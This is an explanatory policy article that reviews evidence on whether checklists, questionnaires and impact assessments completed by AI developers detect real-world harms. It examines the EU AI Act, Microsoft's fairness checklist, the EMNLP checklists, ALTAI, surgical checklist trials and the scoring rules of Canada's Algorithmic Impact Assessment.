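# Do checklists and questionnaires completed by AI developers detect real-world harms? The evidence and the alternatives

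## What developer-completed checklists are, and what it means for one to detect a harm

A developer-completed instrument is a checklist, questionnaire or form about an AI system, answered by the people who build or deploy it. Companies use these forms in product reviews, and legislators have begun to write them into law. The forms cost little and can cover parts of a project that outsiders seldom see. It is less clear whether they reveal the harms that people later suffer from the system, because respondents have a stake in the answers and give most of them before anyone outside the company has used the product.

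The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, relies heavily on self-assessment. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring, education and law enforcement. For nearly all of them, according to the 2024 wording on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider checks its own system through a procedure called internal control, without an outside body. The provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* explains. Biometric systems are the exception, but even their providers may choose internal control if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, write that independent "notified bodies" also evaluate hiring and education systems, but the text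 of Article 43 does not support this.

Some deployers must complete a separate form. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it (Future of Life Institute). They must then send the authorities a completed template, which includes a questionnaire written by the EU's AI Office (Springlex, 2024).

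A 2026 amendment changed parts of the Act, including Article 43, and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The 2024 text lets the Commission move the self-assessed uses to outside assessment, and requires it to consider how effective internal control has been at preventing or minimising risks. So the EU will at some point need to know whether self-assessment works.

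*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they also have a stake in the question. The paper also warns that independent auditing could itself "devolve into a checkbox exercise".

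### Four kinds of form

The simplest instrument is the yes/no checklist. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), commissioned by the EU's data protection board, includes the item "Are data sources documented?" Galdon Clavell wrote it for auditors, who are supposed to look for evidence behind each answer, but a team completing the same item alone only has to tick a box. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) report in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* that most AI ethics checklists at the time took the yes/no form. They object that this form presents complicated decisions as "a deceptively simple compliance process".

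In an open questionnaire, developers explain their reasoning in prose. Microsoft's fairness checklist is of this type despite its name. One item, "Scrutinize resulting system vision for potential fairness-related harms to stakeholder groups", needs a written answer rather than a tick, though a hurried team can write just one sentence.

Impact assessments are structured sets of questions about a system's possible effects, usually answered before deployment. Some assign points to each answer, and the total determines a risk level and the safeguards the organisation must adopt. Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms works this way. A scored question might look like this invented example: "Can the person affected have the decision reversed? Easily, 0 points; with difficulty, 2; not at all, 4." Scores let readers compare systems, but the form's designers chose the points for each answer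 in advance, without knowing the system being assessed.

In a documentation template, developers record facts about the system under fixed headings. The best-known template is the model card, a short record of how developers trained and tested a model. Galdon Clavell's version has a field for "Impact rates per category and profile", meaning how often the system's outcomes affect each group of people. A careful reader can also learn something from a field left empty.

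Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* is an early example, and its designers thought hard about the weaknesses of such checklists. Madaio and three colleagues developed it with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, first through 14 interviews and then through workshops in which 38 people marked up draft items. The checklist covers six stages of a product's life, from the first idea ("envision") to the period after launch ("evolve"). It lists five types of harm: unfair allocation of opportunities or resources, worse service for some people than for others, stereotyping, denigration, and over- or under-representation. It also includes several prompts to consider abandoning the product.

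The checklist also instructs teams to look beyond its own items. They should test with varied users even if the system meets every fairness criterion, because it may cause harms that the criteria do not cover. They should also build in a way to shut the system down and, after launch, watch for groups of users they had not expected. Testing and monitoring are separate methods from the checklist, so if a team finds a problem through them, the checklist contributed by prompting the team to look but did not itself detect the problem.

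It is doubtful that teams would follow checklist items that call for monitoring fairness after release. Practitioners told Madaio and colleagues that such monitoring would be hard. Their teams already tracked adoption, revenue and speed in live products, but not fairness, even where they had assessed it before release. The study collected opinions about a checklist and suggestions for improving it, but did not measure whether any product became fairer.

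### Who does the checking, and when

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the company. A company's own staff conduct first-party audits, contractors conduct second-party audits, and people with no contractual tie to the company conduct third-party audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses nearly the same definitions. A developer-completed form is a first-party instrument, no matter who designed it.

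These labels are used inconsistently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows an older convention, in which a second-party auditor acts for the other side of a contract, such as a government agency buying software, and a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. Under that convention, work by journalists and academics does not count as auditing. Company funding makes the labels harder to apply. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid for a study of its own product, which several of its employees co-authored, and marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter. It is safer to distinguish third-party audits from outside tests. A third-party audit is an assessment against stated criteria by a body independent of the developer. An outside test is designed and run by people who neither built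 nor deployed the system, with or without the company's cooperation. ProPublica, a group of investigative journalists, ran an outside test when it analysed a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. It found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

Impact assessments are hard to classify in this scheme. In principle anyone could carry one out, but Raji and colleagues observe that most proposals leave this to the organisation being assessed, which also decides which outsiders to consult. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) separates impact assessments from audits partly for that reason, and partly because an external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on.

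Timing matters as much as independence. A check before deployment can prevent harm, but it has to rely on test data and guesses about how people will use the product. A check after deployment can draw on what happened, but some people may already have been harmed. Early checks also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit conclusion about a leading AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks" as the developer adjusts the model and users change their habits. The 2024 text of Article 43 requires a provider to repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification" of the system, but who uses the system, or how far they trust it, can change without any modification. The Act covers monitoring after release in a separate chapter.

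### Four steps to detecting a harm

A harm is a bad effect on somebody, such as a wrongful arrest or a mortgage refused because of the applicant's race. A deployment-stage harm arises from how a system behaves, or how people use it, once real people depend on it. Some of these harms come from flaws that were in the software from the start and that a good test would have found. Others come about only through use. Brundage and colleagues give addiction to AI as an example.

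A new risk is a kind of harm that no item on the form names, even if people already know about it. For example, physical injury by a machine would be a new risk for a team that relied only on Microsoft's fairness checklist.

When, then, does a form detect a harm? Four things have to happen:

1. An item asks about the harm.
2. The respondent knows the answer.
3. The respondent gives it candidly.
4. Someone acts on it.

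The first step can fail for outside testers as well as for developers. The US standards agency NIST regularly tests face recognition software from many companies. According to Raji and colleagues, those tests did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019, so for years the agency missed that such software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Forms meant for every kind of system are especially likely to fail at this step because they can be too general for a particular use. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later paper by Madaio, Chen and colleagues on adapting the Microsoft checklist, takes up this problem. An open prompt ("what other harms might occur?") easily gets past the first step, but detection then depends entirely on the second, because the respondent has to think of the harm unaided.

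Developers often have innocent reasons for not knowing about a harm. Before release, there may be no harm to know about yet, and after release, a team that tracks revenue and speed will learn about those rather than harms. Developers also tend to know their customers better than the other people a product affects. Raji and colleagues point to companies that make policing software, which naturally focus on what police officers want from it and may know little about what the people being policed expect.

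Some practitioners who helped with the Microsoft checklist described incentives that could discourage candour. One feared that any item with a number to meet would be "easy to game, without making things more fair". Another thought that the way companies reward product managers pushes them to look as if they had done the right thing. Studies of people filling in a form are better evidence than these worries about what people might do with one.

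The fourth step, acting on the answer, stretches the ordinary meaning of "detect". But a form doesn't protect people if its answers are correct and candid but regularly ignored. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation campaigns. Amazon, however, abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. That was a review and not a form, but it shows that a developer can complete all four steps when it chooses to.

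Steps that are each fairly likely can still add up to an unlikely whole. Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that an item covers a given harm with probability 0.7, that the respondent then knows the answer with probability 0.6, gives it candidly with probability 0.8, and that someone acts with probability 0.7. The chance that the form detects the harm is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24,

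or about one in four. Perfect candour would raise it only to 0.29.

The multiplication is exact if each number is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the numbers are separate averages over many companies and many harms, it holds only when the steps are independent, and they may well not be. A company that takes care over its questions probably also knows more about its product and is readier to act. In another invented case, half of all companies manage each step with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.45. The average for every step is 0.7, and multiplying the averages gives 0.24 again, but the true average rate of detection is 0.43, since the careful companies catch 81% of harms and the careless ones 4%. Dependence raises the average detection rate in this example, but nearly all of the detection happens at the careful companies, which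 needed the form least. Dependence can also lower the rate, if the harms covered by the most pointed questions are the ones most damaging to admit.

### What a form can do besides detecting harm

A checklist that detects few harms may still be worth completing. Madaio and colleagues compare AI checklists with those used in other fields. Pilots and surgeons use checklists largely as memory aids, so they don't skip known steps. Structural engineers use them to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. The engineers' approach seems to fit AI better, though Madaio and colleagues concede that there is little research on whether it works even in engineering.

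Forms can also make clear whose job it is to raise concerns. One practitioner complained that "there's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something", so anyone who raised a concern became a nuisance. A required item gives that person a reason to speak. A completed form also leaves a record. Verma and colleagues describe poor documentation as one of the main obstacles to auditing AI systems. With a dated statement of what a company believed about its product, an investigator can compare that belief with what happened later.

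The danger is false assurance, meaning confidence in a system's safety based on the completed form rather than on evidence. A practitioner in the Microsoft study had seen people tick the items on security checklists and conclude that they were good when they "were not good."

Three other methods start from evidence about the system itself. Field monitoring systematically measures a system's behaviour and effects while people are using it. Incident reporting collects records of events in which a system caused or nearly caused harm. Calculating an incident rate from those records also requires the exposure, which is the number of miles, patients or conversations in which an incident could have occurred. In outside testing, which can form part of a third-party audit, people who did not build the system test it and choose what to look for.

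## Studies of people filling in AI checklists

Many organisations have published AI checklists, but few have tested whether they work. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) notes that the OECD's online catalogue listed 703 tools for trustworthy AI by March 2024. The most direct evidence about what happens when people fill in a form comes from a classroom study, an analysis of checklists that researchers submitted with their papers, and some small pilots. There is much better evidence about the checklist surgeons use, but the results are mixed.

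### Reviews of the field

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) looked for tests of such tools. It distinguishes usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the change its designers wanted). A template for documenting datasets is usable if an engineer can complete it without much trouble, and effective if, say, companies that adopt it then misuse data less often.

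Researchers chose 27 varied tools from a list of 243 and read 37 publications about them. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, and only four publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two of those four studied "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. Neither setting is well suited to finding out whether a released product harmed fewer people.

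Many evaluations have one person use a tool, often with a public dataset such as US census records from 1994. They leave out the manager who has to approve the time and the colleagues who have to act on the result. Ease of use can also mislead, since people may trust an easy tool too much. But the 27 tools that Berman and colleagues covered were not a random sample, and most were not forms (ten were software kits). The researchers also read only public evaluations, and companies may have run better ones internally.

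Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, mapped 390 tools that people use, or could use, to audit AI systems. They counted 41 checklists and other self-assessments, and 75 statements of principles. Only about 43 tools were for discovering harms, and that group includes incident databases, bug bounties and educational material. They also interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, recruited mostly through their own professional networks. Some found the available checklists and frameworks too vague, and some found them too narrowly focused on fairness. One interviewee at a large technology company said that "a template or a checklist is not the right answer", but added that many organisations don't know where to start and that a tool with a built-in framework helps them.

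Kijewski and her co-authors reviewed 17 earlier reviews of practical tools for AI ethics, about half of them specific to health care. They found plenty of tools for designing and developing a system but few for monitoring it in use. One review reported that no tool it covered came with an explanation of how its designers had made sure it was valid and reliable. Another reported that fewer than a third of the tools it covered directly addressed how to judge whether using them had succeeded. The reviews probably overlap, so the same weak tools may be counted several times.

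The searches behind all three papers ended in 2022 or 2023. The papers show that hardly anyone had measured the effects of these tools by then, but they don't show that the tools have no effect.

### A classroom test of three real forms

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, gave 38 students real impact assessment forms and compared their views before and after. The students were taking a university course on the ethics of AI, and all had some knowledge of machine learning. In one 80-minute class on Zoom in March 2023, they worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two representatives of the users. Each team worked on one of three forms: Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms, a similar one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft's impact assessment template,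 which is separate from its fairness checklist.

The product was an imaginary AI system that could hold a lifelike video conversation. Half the teams imagined selling it as a general-purpose product whose users choose what kind of character to talk to, and the other half as an interviewer that screens job applicants.

Afterwards, the students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, while their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. They also assigned more responsibility to machine learning experts for dealing with the problems (4.24 before, 4.50 after). Half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no comparison group that discussed the product without a form, so an hour of talking about what could go wrong might have raised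 concern by itself.

When Johnson and Heidari asked the class for the top three issues, several students now named issues that nobody had listed beforehand, including job losses and the need for records that would let an auditor trace failures. More students suggested remedies than before.

However, the students' new worries tended to depend on which form they had used. Five students who had used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping among their top concerns afterwards, and nobody who had used another form did. Several students who had used the US government form, the only one of the three with a question about people under 18, worried about how the general-purpose product would affect children.

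This comparison between forms is the most informative part of the study because every team had both a form and a discussion, and Johnson and Heidari assigned students to teams at random. But the numbers are tiny, and teammates talked to each other, so five students could represent as few as two conversations.

If the pattern is real, a form helps teams notice the harms it lists. A team that would never have thought about children will think about them when it reaches the question. The form doesn't help in this way with a new risk that no item covers. Respondents may even pay less attention to that risk than they would have without the form, if they treat the items as a guide to what matters. The classroom study can't show whether this happens. Students had room for only three issues, so they may have left out an issue they still had in mind to fit in one the form suggested. Their answers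 about job losses are a little encouraging, although an item on the form may have prompted those too.

If ten teams using the same form all report stereotyping as their main risk, they may agree because of the form rather than because of their products.

Many of the students' complaints were about the first two of the four steps to detecting a harm, which are that an item asks about it and that the respondent knows the answer. One student noticed that the Canadian form didn't ask about accessibility or which groups the system could hurt most. (Canada has since added questions on accessibility.) Many said they knew too little about the product to answer, and one team "made a lot of assumptions" about how people would use it. This was partly because the exercise gave students only a short description of the product. But Johnson and Heidari wrote the description to match what a real team knows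 when a product is still an idea, which is when reformers most want teams to do these assessments.

Students with the general-purpose product had particular trouble. One wrote that the Canadian questionnaire seemed meant for someone who both builds a model and applies it in a particular field, so it fitted badly when the model could be used in many fields. The same student noticed a more basic weakness. Many of the questions about safeguards were about whether a procedure existed, not what it had to contain, so a company with a worthless procedure could truthfully answer yes. Another student, puzzled by the form's points, wanted to see which alternative answers would lower the score.

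The students had no employer, no customers and no launch date. The study therefore reveals very little about the third step, candour.

### What researchers wrote on 3,214 checklists

Respondents' effort and candour are easier to study when they have something at stake. Researchers who submit papers to the leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP) have to complete a "Responsible NLP" checklist. One of these conferences, EMNLP 2025, published the checklists of the papers it accepted. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 of them, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from a second tier called Findings. Each checklist has 23 questions, answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable", for a total of 73,922 responses. For most questions, authors should point to the relevant section of the paper if they answer "yes" and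 explain why if they answer "no".

The headline results look bad, but they rest on rough measures. Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 explanations for "no" answers in the main track. Authors had left 213 of them empty and had written ten words or fewer in another 721, so about 45% fell short of the standard. In their abstract, Jinnath and Zhao describe these as "poor or badfaith". A word count can't detect bad faith and isn't a reliable test of quality. One example explanation in the paper's own appendix, "The artifacts are used with their original license", would fail because it has only eight words. The empty boxes, about one in ten, are better evidence of neglect.

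Many checklists also contained contradictory answers. An author might answer "no" when asked whether the work used or created any datasets, code or models, and then "yes" when asked whether the paper documents them. The abstract reports contradictions in 6% of checklists, but the detailed results show them in 281 of the 1,809 in the main track, or 15.5%, and in 18.1% in Findings. The higher figures are probably right, since the paper includes the main-track counts. These contradictions suggest haste, or perhaps confusion about the broader question. Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling the follow-up questions after a "no", which would prevent the contradictions but also remove a useful sign of inattention.

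The most quoted figure is likely to be that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, but "dismissed" is too strong a word for many of them. The question on the form was "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" This asks about what the paper contains, so "no" can be a candid answer. The 53% also appears to cover everyone who did not answer "yes", without separating "no" from "not applicable", and some papers do carry little risk.

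Authors still seem to have given the question less thought than it deserved. Of those who answered "no", 17.1% gave no explanation, compared with 3.1% for the question about whether they had described their use of AI assistants. Some authors who answered "yes" cited a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check whether the cited sections answered the questions, so the number of sound "yes" answers is unknown.

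Authors may have a reason to prefer "yes". In an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, cited by Jinnath and Zhao, Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, and that some authors gave the same answer to every item. Better papers may do more of the things on the checklist, but authors who notice the pattern could conclude that answering "yes" improves their chances of acceptance.

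The EMNLP checklists show how thousands of technically expert people treat a compulsory form when their answers are unlikely to be checked closely. They may make the practice look better than it is, since rejected papers are missing and the authors apparently knew that the forms would become public. Companies are in a different position. They have lawyers, customers and sometimes legal duties, which might make them answer more carefully. But they also have more to lose by admitting a problem, and outsiders can seldom compare their answers with their products, whereas anyone can read a checklist next to the paper it describes. The analysis also contains no information about harm, so it can't show whether authors who skipped the question on risks went on to release anything that hurt people.

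### ALTAI and the radiology products

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI, is a voluntary form aimed at people who build and deploy AI systems. It came from a group of experts that the European Commission set up in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, industry and politics, according to *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*. The group published ethics guidelines in 2019 and turned them into the self-assessment list in 2020. Its questions fall under seven headings:

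- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

ALTAI also has an online version, which rates the system under each heading and generates recommendations. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, from April 2026, still builds on ALTAI, treating it as a "procedural anchor" for AI in medicine.

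*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* describes three pilot projects in SHAPES, a European health-technology programme, that completed the list for their own systems. They scored best on transparency and worst on technical robustness and safety. It is mildly reassuring that teams will give themselves poor marks on something so important, at least in a research project, but self-ratings can't show whether the marks were right. The teams found the tool easy to use, but its recommendations were so long and so hard to apply that the researchers wrote a new list. This resembles the gap between usability and effectiveness that Berman and colleagues had warned about.

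Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, answered a questionnaire as outsiders, using only public documents, for 14 AI products already on sale to radiologists. All 14 had European certification in a medium-to-high risk class. Of the 55 questions, 15 came from ALTAI and the rest from other guidelines, so the results are not ALTAI scores. For each question, a product earned one point if the information was fully available, half a point if it was partly available and nothing if it was missing.

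The median product scored 29.1%, with a range of 6.4% to 60.9%. Ten products had published performance results, but only five had any on whether they performed equally well for different groups of patients. One vendor discussed the harm a wrong diagnosis could do and judged it negligible. No vendor had published how it monitored its product for bias.

These scores measure public disclosure. Fehr and colleagues did not test whether the published information was correct, and regulators or hospitals may have seen documents that the public had not. One researcher did all the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website in January 2023. The study also does not show how the vendors themselves would have completed ALTAI.

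The study does show that a product could pass certification even though patients and their doctors can't look up basic facts about its safety. It also suggests that lists of questions are more useful when outsiders answer them. A developer's confident answer can hide a gap in the evidence, whereas an outsider who finds no evidence records a zero. However, a zero doesn't always mean the evidence is missing, since the vendor may know the answer and keep it private.

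### The surgical checklist

People who believe in checklists usually take surgery as their model. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues tested a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization in eight hospitals around the world. The list covers steps such as confirming the patient's identity. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with any complication fell from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Hospitals in many countries adopted the list, and some governments made it compulsory.

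The Canadian province of Ontario pressed all its hospitals to use surgical checklists, which let researchers test them in ordinary conditions. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The death rate was 0.71% before adoption and did not differ significantly afterwards, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research.

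A study of this size could hardly have missed an effect like the one in 2009. Each period covered more than 100,000 operations. Taking 100,000 as a round number, a death rate of 0.71% means about 710 deaths. The 2009 study saw deaths fall by 47%, which would have left about 376. Chance alone makes the difference between two counts of this size vary by roughly

√(710 + 710) ≈ 38,

so a drop of 334 would have stood out clearly. A drop of 5%, or about 36 deaths, would have been lost in the noise. The Ontario result is strong evidence against a large benefit in those hospitals in the first few months, but a small one remains possible.

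One explanation for the large difference in results is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study, thought the hospitals' claims of 100% compliance were unlikely to be true, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* supports the suspicion, reporting that compliance fell short there and varied between surgical specialties. If Leape is right, the hospitals' reports of their own checklist use were also inaccurate.

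Another possibility is that checklists help most where care is worse to begin with. Patients in the 2009 study were twice as likely to die as those in Ontario, although they may have had riskier operations. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a teaching hospital in Chile, suggests this explanation. It found that patients' odds of dying fell by almost 30% after the hospital adopted the checklist.

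A third explanation is that the benefit in 2009 came from the effort around the checklist. Deaths fell in that study even though staff did not complete every item, and people still argue about whether the list or a change of culture caused the fall. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general trend in Scottish hospitals is unlikely to be the cause. But the data can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the rest of the programme.

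*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found equally mixed results in the wider literature. In one American study of 6,935 operations, the infection rate after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while the overall rate of surgical infections barely changed.

Of these explanations, ticking without checking is the most worrying for AI, because an AI form is much easier to fill in without doing the checks. A surgical item usually concerns a simple act that colleagues in the room can see, whereas an AI item often calls for a judgement about future users, which one person may make alone. Surgeons also use their checklist as a memory aid, so even its best results would not show that a checklist can reveal a danger nobody had thought of. Hospitals count deaths and complications whether or not anybody uses a checklist, which is how surgeons learned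 that theirs sometimes fails, but few AI developers have an equivalent count.

### The defenders' reply

Some people who write checklists accept much of this criticism but say it misses the purpose of a checklist. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training*, call a checklist "a structural tool, not a replacement for ethical reflection". Theirs consists of open-ended questions for people learning to review AI projects in health care. They report that a one-hour session is typically enough for trainees to come up with five to ten questions that matter for a particular project. They also reject their critics' proposal to measure ethical concerns numerically, writing that a score may help a group agree but "must never be the final word".

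Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, extend the method beyond health care, using ALTAI's seven headings. They say their list is deliberately incomplete because it is meant to help people who don't know where to begin, and that trainees should add to it and argue about it. In eleven pilots between April and October 2026, they tried the training on more than 400 people, including engineers, students, policymakers and members of research ethics committees.

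In the pilots, the harms that came to mind depended on the respondent's profession as well as on what the form named. Given the same list and the same case, people with legal training went quickly to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with robustness and safety. Technical experts sometimes focused on one technical problem and overlooked the rest. A list that prompts an engineer to consider privacy is therefore useful. Mixed teams might do even better, though the pilots did not test that.

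The reply is persuasive about training, but less so about forms that companies complete to satisfy a regulator or a manager. In the pilots, a facilitator made participants justify their choices and had notes on issues that a stalled group might have missed. Few companies will have a facilitator when they fill in a form. Prégent and Grinbaum also relied on informal feedback and did not measure what participants learned, so it is unknown whether using the list helps people find more problems than three hours of discussion without it would.

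## Canada's scored questionnaire for government algorithms

Canada's federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any automated system that makes or supports an official decision about a person or a business, such as whether to grant a visa or pay a benefit, and then publish the results. The assessment is one of the three forms that Johnson and Heidari tested in a classroom. Departments have more at stake than students or trainees when they fill it in, because their answers determine which rules they must follow.

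The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, maintains the form. The rule behind the form is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The directive covers software that only assists an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

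### How the scoring works

An early version of the questionnaire took 35 minutes to complete, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. It had grown to 85 questions by late 2024, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026, lists 106. Of these, 65 add points for risk and 41 add points for mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risk.

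| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total risk | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| Total mitigation | 41 | 77 |

The risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level. Level I (little to no impact) is up to 25%, Level II (moderate) is 26% to 50%, Level III (high) is 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) is 76% or more. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77) has 15% deducted from its risk score.

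Suppose a system has a raw risk score of 90:

90 ÷ 169 ≈ 53.3%, which is Level III.

With 62 mitigation points, the department can deduct 15%:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 ≈ 45.3%, which is Level II.

Because the deduction is all or nothing, the system would have stayed at Level III with 61 mitigation points, and the department would have gained no more with all 77 than it did with 62. The deduction changes the level only for systems that start a little above a boundary. A system that starts at 60%, for example, falls to 51% and remains at Level III.

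Adding up points from such different areas produces some odd results. The data questions, on topics such as personal information and security classification, carry almost a third of the risk points, slightly more than the questions about the system's impact on people's rights, health and income. A system with no data points can score at most 114 out of 169, or 67%, so it can't reach Level IV however badly it might hurt people. A system with the maximum points for decision and impact and none elsewhere would score 60, or 36%, and be rated Level II.

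Those are extreme cases, since real systems will score some points in most areas. But a moderate total can still hide a serious danger in one area, and readers have to check the individual answers to find it.

### What a department saves at a lower level

The level determines which duties apply. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, several duties no longer apply when a system drops from Level III to Level II.

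| Duty | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A person must make the final decision |
| Explanation | A published explanation of common results | Individual reasons for each client whom the department refuses a benefit or service |
| Notice | A plain-language notice that the department uses an automated system | The notice, plus published documentation about the system |
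| Staff training | Documentation | Documentation and compulsory courses |
| Approval | None | The deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| Backup plans | None | Plans for when the system is unavailable |

Peer review is the same at both levels: the department must consult at least one expert.

In the worked example, 62 points for safeguards would allow the department to turn people down without a person making the final decision. Other laws might still entitle those people to reasons, since the directive's duties add to existing legal requirements. The 62 points are weak evidence that the safeguards work, because many of the questions only ask whether a procedure exists, as a student in the classroom test noticed.

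The difference between the two levels may have narrowed since 2023. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments of 24 June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had proposed that the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme approve systems at Levels I and II as well, and that a public notice be required at every level. The May 2026 page on the form still lists human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

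A completed form for an employment insurance model shows how few requirements applied at Level I, the lowest level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the model a raw risk score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a Level I rating. The model looks for claims "where a recalculation will not result in any change", according to the government's public AI register, quoted in *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). At Level I, the department did not have to obtain peer review or notify claimants, and it could issue decisions without direct human involvement.

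If the model wrongly put a claim in that group, the claimant might miss out on money and never learn that software was involved. The form contains no evidence that this has happened, and the low level may be right if such errors are rare and easy to correct.

### A low score for not knowing

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells respondents who don't know the answer to a question to "select the lowest score option", which is the most questionable rule in its instructions. The rule is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But it is lenient for the risk questions, where a department that doesn't know how long a wrong decision would affect someone gets the same points as one that has established that the effect would be brief.

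A few unknown answers can lower a system's level. The system with a raw score of 90 would fall to Level II if it lost six points, because 84 is 49.7% of the maximum. The 20 impact questions are worth an average of 2.6 points each, so unknown answers to three of them could be enough. The department could therefore reach Level II by not finding out the answers, when it would otherwise need to earn 62 mitigation points.

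This affects unstudied risks most. If the form lists such a risk, an honest respondent has to choose the lowest score for it. If the form doesn't list it, the risk adds nothing to the score. Either way, the total is the same as it would be for a system that somebody had checked and found safe, so the form can give false assurance even when respondents answer honestly.

Scoring unknown answers low makes some sense at the design stage, when a team may know little about its project. If every unknown answer scored the maximum, many new projects would start at Level III or IV, and departments might respond by guessing or by putting off the form. It would be better to keep the low score but publish the number of unknown answers next to it, so that readers could distinguish a system with few risks from one that its department barely understands.

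### The checks around the form

The Secretariat says departments should complete the form when design begins and again before the system goes into production, and publish the second version. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. On its May 2026 page, the Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or rank at Level III or IV, and concedes that risks are "difficult to fully anticipate" during development.

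Repeating the form helps if the team has learned something since the first round. By the second round, it should at least know which data and algorithm it is using, but the rule about unknown answers still applies.

Peer review is a more direct remedy for a score that is too low. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first check the department's answers against the available information to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new form, they should pause the review until the department resolves them. The guide recommends allowing one to three months for the whole review.

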